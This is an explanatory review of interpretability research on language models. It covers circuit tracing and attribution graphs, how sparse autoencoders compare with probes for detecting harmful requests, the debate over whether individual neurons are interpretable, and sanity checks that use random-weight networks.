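*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens explanations. On a prompt about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in the first layer. But if the model does build up the concept over seven layers, the shorter explanation is less faithful.

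To explain one answer, the researchers build an attribution graph:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record where each attention head attends and how much the model rescales the stream. They hold both fixed from then on.
2. They replace the feed-forward steps with the transcoder's features. At each layer and token position they add an error node, which holds the difference between the true output and the transcoder's.
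3. They calculate how much each node contributes to each later one. With attention and rescaling fixed, a feature's input is a plain sum of these contributions.
4. They remove the nodes and connections that matter least to the answer. The default setting leaves about a tenth of the nodes and gives up about 20% of the behaviour explained.

The contribution in the third step, from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$, is

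$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ measures how much of what it writes reaches the target's input. A person then sorts the surviving features into groups with related meanings.

The replacement model reproduces the original model's output on the prompt exactly, but only because its error nodes supply whatever the features miss, much as the residual does in Steerling-8B. The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers have to test it on that model.

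### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. The model completes one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorized a similar sentence.

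In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that make the model more likely to name a capital. Both groups feed into features that promote "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to Austin, so the model seems to use the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

The team then intervened on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "name a capital" features largely unchanged, and the model gave other state capitals. Suppressing the "name a capital" features made it continue with something that wasn't a capital. When the team suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

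The swap is convincing because a memorized link between Dallas and Austin can't explain it. But it supports only a coarse account, because the researchers changed whole groups of features, pushed them to negative values instead of zero, and chose the range of layers where the intervention had the most effect. These experiments can't check the much finer predictions of a graph with thousands of connections.

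Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs' finer predictions in bulk. A graph's estimate of how much one feature influenced another agreed fairly well with the effect of removing the first feature (a rank correlation of 0.72). When they changed the activations in both the replacement model and the original, the effects were similar one layer later but differed more with each layer after that.

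### Prompts that the graphs don't explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is their own impression, and the examples they published come from the successes. They say that even in those cases they described only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

Error nodes account for some of the failures. When a user asked in scrambled spelling for a password-stealing program, Claude refused, but nobody could trace where the refusal came from because nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes.

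Circuit tracing also doesn't explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows that this came from the earlier "Sally", but not why an attention head attended to it, because the method takes attention patterns as given. The gap is worse for multiple-choice questions. Asked when the Second World War ended, the model chose option B, 1945. The graph traced "B" to the letter beside the right answer without showing how the model identified that answer. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" for these cases.

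The graphs also include only active features, but an answer can depend on a feature that is inactive. For example, the team had to compare prompts about a famous name and an invented one to find the model's suppressed tendency to decline questions.

Reading a graph also takes time. Lindsey and colleagues write that they can usually see the overall picture within one or two hours, before running experiments to confirm it. Anthropic estimated a few hours for prompts of only tens of words, while current models write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. The company published its tracing software for open-weight models in May 2025, so outsiders can now do this work too. But Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) concedes that autoencoders and graphs "don't speak for themselves".

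### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

If sparse features are the concepts a model uses, they should work well as detectors. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether they could detect harmful user requests, even those accompanied by a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around the model's refusals.

They compared two kinds of probe on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. An ordinary linear probe used all the activations at one layer, and a sparse probe used only a few of the autoencoder's features. They trained both on 4,046 prompts. The main test used another 3,850 prompts from other sources, including jailbreaks that weren't in the training set and harmless requests made to look harmful, such as requests for synonyms of words in a dangerous instruction. They expected the sparse probe to do well on this test because a probe limited to a few features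 should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. No single feature could separate even the training prompts. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap with the ordinary probe.

The team trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of on $x$. This probe could use every feature at once, but it still did significantly worse on the new prompts than a probe trained on $x$. Choosing the wrong features can't explain the gap, so the reconstruction had probably lost information about harmful intent.

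In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse features in situations where they might be expected to help, such as scarce data, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. Simple probes on the activations did better on average in each situation, and adding sparse features to a collection of other methods brought no consistent gain.

Smith and colleagues made sparse autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the field had overinvested in them. The features did help them quickly find flaws in their dataset, such as differences in formatting between the harmful and harmless prompts, but Kantamneni and colleagues could find such flaws about as well with simpler tools.

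These results are strong evidence against using sparse features as detectors when someone already knows what to look for and has labelled examples. They are weaker evidence about whether sparse features help explain a model, because even a probe that recognizes harmful requests perfectly doesn't show how the model recognizes them, or whether the model uses the same information as the probe.

### What the dictionaries leave out

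Researchers call an autoencoder's list of features a dictionary, and usually judge it by the share of variance it fails to reconstruct:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. An FVU of 0.1 means that the dictionary explains 90% of the variance.

This figure can be very misleading, as Delisle and Tan showed in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026). Language models produce a few enormous activations, which attention heads use as a default place to attend and which depend little on what the text is about. Because of them, a single direction can hold 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. A dictionary that gets this direction right scores well whatever else it misses. If the direction's share of the variance is $w_1$ and the dictionary reconstructs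 it almost perfectly, the error on everything else is

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}}{1 - w_1}$$

Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the remaining "content" variance unexplained. That 33% is about 890 times the reported error. Across the models they measured, dictionaries with 64 active features left 12% to 33% of the content variance unexplained.

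The dominant direction also distorts which features look important. Many different combinations of features can rebuild it, and each training run produces a different one. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no counterpart in a dictionary trained from another random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. Researchers often rank features this way to choose which to study, so they may be choosing features that another training run would not produce.

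A simple remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards. When Delisle and Tan did this, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. Coverage improved less. The content error fell by about a third in Qwen but by less than 5% in the other models.

Their dictionaries were small, with only four features per dimension, and larger ones leave less out. But the gains diminish. Shi and colleagues quote a curve that Engels and coauthors fitted to published dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, with $m$ features:

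$$\text{FVU} \approx 0.186 + 2.708\, m^{-0.317}$$

On this curve, going from about 16,000 features to about a million lowers the unexplained share from 31% to 22%. Extrapolated beyond the sizes anyone measured, the curve levels off at 18.6%, though a different kind of method might not have the same floor. Larger dictionaries tend to fail on the same passages as smaller ones, so the unexplained part isn't just random noise.

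### Better dictionaries and a different use for them

Some researchers have responded to these results by changing how autoencoders are trained. A Matryoshka autoencoder orders its features and requires the first few to reconstruct the activations alone, then the first few hundred, and so on. General features therefore have to work without the more specific ones that could otherwise absorb part of their role. In a benchmark of more than 200 dictionaries, this design ranked first on five of eight measures, although its reconstruction was only average. *Tree SAE* (2026) extends the idea by learning explicit hierarchies of features.

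Another design trains the dictionary to preserve the model's output instead of its activations. At one place in a model, an ordinary dictionary used 593 features for a direction that had almost no effect on the output beyond the first token, while the new dictionary used two. But the new dictionary's features vary more between training runs, and it can preserve the output through different computations from the model's own.

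Lindsey and colleagues defend the approach because it can reveal mechanisms that researchers hadn't thought to look for, whereas a probe tests a hypothesis someone already has. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, the team expected it to write the second line without planning the rhyme. But the graph showed that features for "rabbit" were active before the second line began, and suppressing them made the model end the line differently. Smith and colleagues also see sparse features as promising for exploring unexplained failures.

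The strongest case for sparse features is that they help researchers find things they didn't expect, since the detection tests didn't measure this. Their success at this is hard to score because the team didn't record its expectations in advance. Although the method sometimes finds surprises, finding none is only weak evidence that there are none. Lindsey and colleagues say an audit with their tools would very likely miss important computations.

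### Decomposing the weights instead

Other researchers think it is better to decompose a model's weights than its activations. Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that reading activations doesn't immediately explain the computations that produced them. Parameter decomposition therefore splits the weights into many simple pieces that add up to the original weights. The model should need only a few of these pieces to process any one input.

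The first version of parameter decomposition, from Apollo Research, mostly recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks, but it took a lot of tuning and sometimes mixed mechanisms together. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) judged that it needed too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings, and they replaced it with a method that switches pieces off at random during training.

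Goodfire's 2026 version, VPD, switches off the combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal does the most damage. This addresses the weakness Drori found in pruning, where a circuit might work only because of one lucky combination. Shi and colleagues report that VPD split about 28 million weights of a four-layer language model into 38,912 pieces, of which roughly 6,500 to 7,000 stayed in use. The number in use hardly changed when they allowed half as many pieces or four times as many, whereas the number of transcoder features in use grew with the size of the dictionary. VPD also covers attention, which the graphs leave out.

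The method doesn't yet meet its own standard, because after 320 steps of searching, the researchers could still find combinations of "unimportant" pieces whose removal drastically changed the output. The model has about 67 million weights, roughly one ten-thousandth as many as DeepSeek-V3, so the method's value for production models is still unproven.

### Variance, loss, prompts and behaviour

Papers may report how much of a model is explained as a share of variance, loss, prompts or behaviour, and these figures can differ widely even for one method. Anthropic's largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, and the largest for Haiku had 21.7%. When the 18-layer transcoder replaced every feed-forward step, without error nodes, the most likely next token stayed the same only half the time. Small errors build up across layers, and the test excluded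 tokens that were easy for the model to predict. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the answer ran from the prompt through features alone, and the rest came from error nodes.

A share of loss depends on what counts as zero. Researchers put the reconstruction in place of the real activations and calculate

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{reconstructed}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

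Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and the loss with the reconstruction is 3.4. If setting the activations to zero raises the loss to 11, the dictionary recovers 95% of the increase. If replacing them with their average raises the loss only to 7, the same dictionary recovers 90%.

The clearest evidence that a component's share of the variance can differ from its effect on behaviour comes from Anthropic's July 2026 study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The researchers calculated one direction for each token in the vocabulary, based on how a small change in the activations affects the model's tendency to produce that token, now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. They approximated each activation with a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. They treat this approximation as the part of the activation that the model can put into words,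 and it never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They split the model's representation of each concept into the part the model can put into words, typically 6–7% of the variance, and the rest. They then swapped one concept for another, such as soccer for rugby, changing only one part at a time and using equal strength for both. The new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the part it can put into words, and in 5% when they swapped the rest.

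The researchers chose the directions for their effect on the model's words and then tested what it said, so some advantage was to be expected. But the small part matters for more than naming things. When they suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. A dictionary could therefore explain 90% of the variance and miss most of what determines an answer that needs such reasoning, or capture it while explaining very little of the variance. The study didn't measure how much of this small part existing dictionaries reconstruct.

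## Measurements of individual neurons in ordinary models

Researchers began training sparse autoencoders because a network's own neurons seemed impossible to interpret. In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped establish that view, argued that it was mistaken and that researchers could study the neurons directly. Several teams have since measured neurons in open models, and their results mostly support Cammarata's claims about single neurons. Critics answer that even a correct description of every neuron would leave most of a model unexplained.

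### From 1.7% to 90%

In 2023 an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had GPT-4 write a short description of each neuron in a version of GPT-2, based on the passages that activated the neuron most strongly. GPT-4 then guessed the neuron's activations on other text from the description alone. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable. Anthropic's raters scored neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron isn't a natural unit for people to understand.

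Cammarata now estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar findings in models with trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3.

The 1.7% and 90% figures can't be compared directly because they measure different things. The first is the share of neurons in a 2019 model whose descriptions predicted their activations well. The second comes from preliminary audits that judged how many jobs each pole has.

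### A gated neuron and its two poles

A neuron in GPT-2 has one set of input weights. In most current language models it has two, and it multiplies the results:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x) \times (u \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers that reaches the neuron from the residual stream, $g$ is the set of gate weights, and $u$ is the second set of weights. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The neuron then multiplies a fixed list of numbers, $w$, by $a$ and adds the result to the stream.

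| Gate sum ($g \cdot x$) | Second sum ($u \cdot x$) | Activation ($a$) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 |

When the gate is open, as in the first two rows, the neuron can strongly add or subtract $w$. Researchers call the positive and negative sides of its activation its two poles. They often study the poles separately, because the inputs that drive a neuron up may have little to do with those that drive it down. A neuron can therefore serve two functions even if each pole serves only one, so a result that holds for 90% of poles may not hold for 90% of neurons.

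*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes "John" more likely both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The gate is open only when the activation is negative, so the neuron promotes "John" by subtracting its output vector $w$. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. The neuron seems to mix hacking with scripture if judged by its inputs, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases.

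### The cat-and-car neuron

Cammarata's argument begins with old evidence from image recognition. The neuron that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars was in InceptionV1, a 2014 network. Researchers studied such neurons partly by generating an image that activated them as strongly as possible. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a report on the essay by the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, explains why this could mislead them. The training photographs contained so many cats and dogs that the procedure tended to add whiskers and fur whether or not the neuron responded to them.

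Cammarata's team made the generated images activate the network in the way real photographs do, and also examined what drove the neuron's activation in the negative direction. The neuron now appeared to detect V shapes. Pointed fox faces, jets of flame and the spray from a fireboat activated it, while round faces, balls and wheels drove its activation in the negative direction.

The other famous example was a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah had presented it as superposition, with the network storing "car" in the dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination of neurons. The supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, including many cars.

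These reinterpretations are plausible, but people can find a common theme in almost any list of examples. A description such as "V shapes" is convincing only if it predicts how the neuron responds to new images.

A retrained version of InceptionV1 provides stronger evidence. Cammarata's team had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original network. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements that other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. This suggests that a design flaw caused much of the difficulty in interpreting the original layer, although knowing this doesn't make the original network any easier to interpret.

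Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also interpretable. A small network might use one neuron for all cars, while a larger one might use separate neurons for different kinds. In a more extreme test, Cammarata cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. Each of the ten was still interpretable but covered more, and one combined the functions of ten earlier curve detectors. The ten should have been hard to interpret if networks respond to a shortage of neurons by packing unrelated features into each one.

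That result counts against the idea that any shortage produces arbitrary mixtures. It is less decisive about superposition, because the toy model of Elhage and colleagues predicts overlap only when features are rarely active, and curves and circles appear in nearly every photograph. The same experiment with rare features would be a stronger test of superposition.

### Growing new responses

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron first responds to one pattern, then also to related ones, and then to patterns related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last patterns would think they were unrelated.

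This neuron is still polysemantic by the usual definition, but if Cammarata is right, its responses are connected. Under superposition, a network could have grouped features in many almost equally good ways, so we would learn very little from the grouping.

The number of jobs a neuron appears to have also depends on how strong an activation must be to count. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the *Titanic* that also responds, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated responses came just before the word "boat", which the labelling tool missed because it used only earlier text. When Cammarata checked small samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata warns against relying too heavily on any one score.

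*NeuronScope* (2026) divides neurons more finely, treating a single neuron's responses as several targets to explain. It separates one neuron's responses into a cluster about causes and another about the use of prepositions. English words such as "since" can express a cause or act as a preposition, so a neuron that simply detected "since" might be counted as detecting one thing or two, depending on the method.

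### Predicting what a neuron will do

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and other colleagues of Cammarata's at Goodfire avoid some of this ambiguity. They group a neuron's activations into "modes" according to which earlier neurons cause them and which later neurons use the result. In Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some neurons were genuinely polysemantic, and one that mainly concerned Colorado had a rare mode for tornadoes.

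AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, which the team tested in three ways:

- A model that had only the description could tell whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- A model guessed the neuron's activation at each token. Where the neuron was strongly active, putting these guesses in place of the real activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching it off.
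- Using the descriptions, a model could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The second and third tests are more impressive, because the descriptions must be used to predict how strongly a neuron responds or to produce an example that the researchers haven't seen. The first test is easier than it sounds, because random text rarely mentions Colorado, so even a vague description can separate it from passages that do. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the model misclassifies 5% of the passages that activate it and 5% of those that don't. Among 100,000 passages, the model would correctly identify 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but it would also wrongly flag about 5,000 others.

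The results also apply mainly to strong activations. Most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, so it is reasonable to focus on them. But descriptions of the strongest activations can't show whether many weak ones together change the model's answer.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in these findings, which makes evidence from other groups more valuable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI considered buying the company or forming a partnership with it during talks, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

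### Circuits made of neurons

Some of that evidence predates the essay. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". The team used 300 pairs of sentences to rank the neurons by their estimated influence, kept the highest-ranked ones, and froze the rest at their average activations. They tested the result on 40 new pairs.

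They measured faithfulness as

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the model's preference for the right verb, in logits. $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit's neurons left to vary, and $\varnothing$ is the model with all its neurons frozen. If the preferences were 4.0, 3.8 and 0.5, faithfulness would be 3.3 divided by 3.5, or 94%. The team also froze only the circuit, which should remove the preference if no other neurons can do the job.

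About 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly. The model has roughly 459,000 neurons, and the team counted a neuron separately at each position in a sentence. Circuits made from sparse autoencoder features needed about as many units.

Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the numbers that a feed-forward step adds to the residual stream instead of the neurons themselves. Each of those numbers sums contributions from every neuron in the layer. Switching to neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller. RelP, a better way of estimating each neuron's influence, closed the remaining gap with autoencoders. It treats the nonlinear parts of the calculation as fixed multipliers and needs one backward pass through the network, compared with ten for the team's version of Integrated Gradients.

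This is a serious argument for using neurons. They belong to the model, so a circuit made from them needs no error nodes to cover what a separate dictionary misses. The method also ranks neurons once instead of searching for a combination that works, which reduces the chance of producing a false circuit in the way Drori described. However, attention keeps running during the tests, and RelP holds its patterns fixed. Like Anthropic's attribution graphs, these circuits therefore can't explain why a head attended to "secretaries" instead of "cars".

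### What neurons add to the answer

Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, studied what neurons contribute rather than what activates them. They used the J-lens, which calculates the token directions used in Anthropic's July 2026 study of what a model can put into words. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

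The 1% counts only neurons that contribute unrelated concepts at once, so it leaves out a neuron that could contribute one concept in a prompt about hacking and an unrelated one in a prompt about scripture. The result also depends on the J-lens, which has errors. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some of the text positions used to calculate the J-lens add a lot of noise, and their improved version of it was better at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

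Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A model's knowledge of a birthday might therefore involve separate neurons for the person, the profession and the season. An investigator could interpret each neuron and still be unable to correct the date by editing just one.

This may also explain how a model with readable neurons can store more facts than it has neurons. Twenty neurons that each indicate whether one property is present can distinguish about a million combinations. Each property remains readable, but the fact depends on how later parts of the model use the combination.

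Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the pressure to compress is much greater, but not in the neurons. Superposition in both places would create too much interference, and correcting it probably wouldn't be worth the effort. Linsefors also points out that VPD, Goodfire's method for splitting up weights, found fewer active pieces in the feed-forward layers than there were neurons. If each neuron did several unrelated jobs, one would expect more pieces. On this view, Cammarata could be right about neurons even though the activations that pass between layers are hard to read.

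Neurons did well in practical tests, considering that they need no extra training. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. Sparse autoencoder features also did worse than trained detectors and, unlike neurons, require training an autoencoder first.

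### How many neurons each token needs

Even perfect descriptions of neurons would be of limited use if a model used most of its neurons on every token. Tigges and colleagues therefore tested how many neurons Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could do without. It is a mixture-of-experts model: its feed-forward layers contain many small groups of neurons, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in each layer. When the researchers kept only the 320 with the strongest activations (7.8%) and set the others to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

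The neurons kept differ from token to token, so the 92.2% removed for one token can still matter for others. The 2.9% rise in loss is not negligible. On the curve Guide Labs fitted to its ordinary left-to-right models, it corresponds to training with nearly 40% less compute, although those models were much smaller and the comparison is rough.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models, of which 17 were dense, and measured how many neurons each had to keep to stay within the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose about twentyfold. The same happened in every dense family.

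| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In these measurements, the explanation of a single token gets longer as models grow, at least when the explanation is a list of neurons. This is compatible with the claim that most neurons have one function, since a model with more specialized neurons might well use more of them. The counts are probably too high, because the strongest activations aren't always the most influential, and a better selection rule could keep fewer neurons.

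The study also gives reason to doubt that Goodfire's 7.8% is typical. Goodfire's test left one expert untouched, and that expert is active for every token. Counting its neurons raises the share kept to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them.

The router may also make expert neurons look more selective. If an expert receives mostly legal text, its neurons will seem to specialize in law whatever they compute. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This result may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself, and inneratom-ai hasn't yet run the check there.

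### Which text the researchers use

A neuron's apparent function depends on the text researchers use to study it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that interpretability is supposed to help with behaviour nobody expected, so descriptions that work on familiar text are not enough. The post suggests testing them on random words, jailbreaks, unusual tokens that make models misbehave, and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. It also asks whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

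The challenge is fair, especially to the 95% figure. The description "fires on Colorado" adds little if the prompt is visibly about Colorado. Goodfire's agents went beyond the original collection by writing new text to activate neurons, but that text was meant to match the descriptions. The descriptions are more likely to fail on text that nobody would think to write from them, such as a jailbreak that activates the Colorado neuron for no obvious reason.

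### Labelled parts and explained answers

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, gave the lowest estimate of how much researchers understand. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, he wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture.

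Potts made the first criticism in October, before the measurements by Tigges and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap, and it is less persuasive now. The second criticism remains strong. Hilton's percentage is harder to assess because it is unclear from the summary what he was counting, so it is better to treat it as a judgement of scale than as a measurement.

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% can both be right, because describing a neuron is a much smaller task than explaining how it interacts with all the others. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for a typical token, which form about 41 billion pairs. Someone who had correctly labelled every neuron and understood how the neurons in 4 million of these pairs interact would still have covered only 0.01% of the pairs. The neurons in most pairs hardly affect each other, so counting every pair exaggerates the remaining work,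 but researchers first have to find out which pairs matter.

Small effects can also add up in a way that descriptions of individual neurons don't show. Suppose that 10,000 neurons each push a model slightly towards "July" or "June" as Kalai's birth month, typically by 0.01 logits and in no consistent direction. Their total would typically be about 1 logit, enough to make one month 2.7 times as likely as the other. Even if every neuron had an accurate description, such as "summer months" or "computer scientists", no single neuron would explain why the model chose July.

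Cammarata accepts that the findings are not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. For narrow questions, researchers can already use neuron labels to build an explanation. Arora and colleagues repeated Anthropic's study of how a model gets from a city to its state's capital, using the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They found small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from the city to the state, and changing those neurons changed the model's answer.

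## Tests in which the right explanation is known in advance

The interventions by Arora and colleagues are good evidence that the neurons they changed matter, but nobody has a correct account of the model to compare with theirs. Researchers can avoid this problem by setting up cases where they already know the right explanation. They can analyse a network that has learned nothing, add a known cause of the model's output to a prompt, or train a hidden behaviour into a model and ask other people to find it. These tests have shown that several popular kinds of explanation are less informative than they look.

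### Networks with random weights

The simplest test is to replace a network's weights with random numbers and explain its outputs again. In 2018 Julius Adebayo, who later co-founded Guide Labs, and coauthors ran this test on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. A map that depends on what the network learned should change completely when the weights become random. Plain gradients passed the test, but the maps from some popular methods barely changed.

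The team also ran an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in a photograph without using the network. Its pictures looked much like saliency maps. An outline of the right object can therefore come from the photograph alone, though such outlines were probably part of the reason people had trusted the maps.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar test on sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and trained autoencoders on the original models and on copies with random weights. A larger language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder. To score a description, the researchers marked words in passages and asked the larger model which marked words activated the feature.

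The trained and random versions of the largest Pythia model had similar scores. This can happen because a word such as "July" starts as the same list of numbers every time it appears, even if those numbers are random. Random layers transform the list but don't erase the difference between "July" and other words, so an autoencoder can still find a feature for "July", and the description "the word July" is accurate.

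In a control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave each word a new random list of numbers every time it occurred. The scores fell to about chance. The trained model with scrambled input therefore did worse on this measure than a model with random weights and normal input, which suggests that the score depends heavily on patterns in the text.

The features did differ in a way the score missed. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

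$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$. A feature that responds only to "July" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to all twelve months has an entropy of about 3.6. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, the features didn't become more complex with depth. But entropy alone isn't enough, because features in the scrambled control also had high entropy.

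These results show that a good description score means little until researchers compare it with the score for a random network. The same comparison is worth making for neurons, since their scores also come from matching descriptions to text. But the results don't show that sparse autoencoders fail to find what a model has learned. Among the smaller Pythia models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, and another team found that autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from a trained chess-playing model than from a random one. Random structure also can't explain why swapping Texas features for California features made Claude answer "Sacramento".

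### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed related to the emotions in the photographs. The scanner had measured so many places that some matched by chance, and the analysis hadn't corrected for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a version of the experiment with BERT, a language model from 2018. The researchers gave it random weights, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, and looked for patterns in its activations that correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative. Some of the correlations passed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. At that threshold, about 12 of every 240 patterns checked will pass by chance in a network that has learned nothing.

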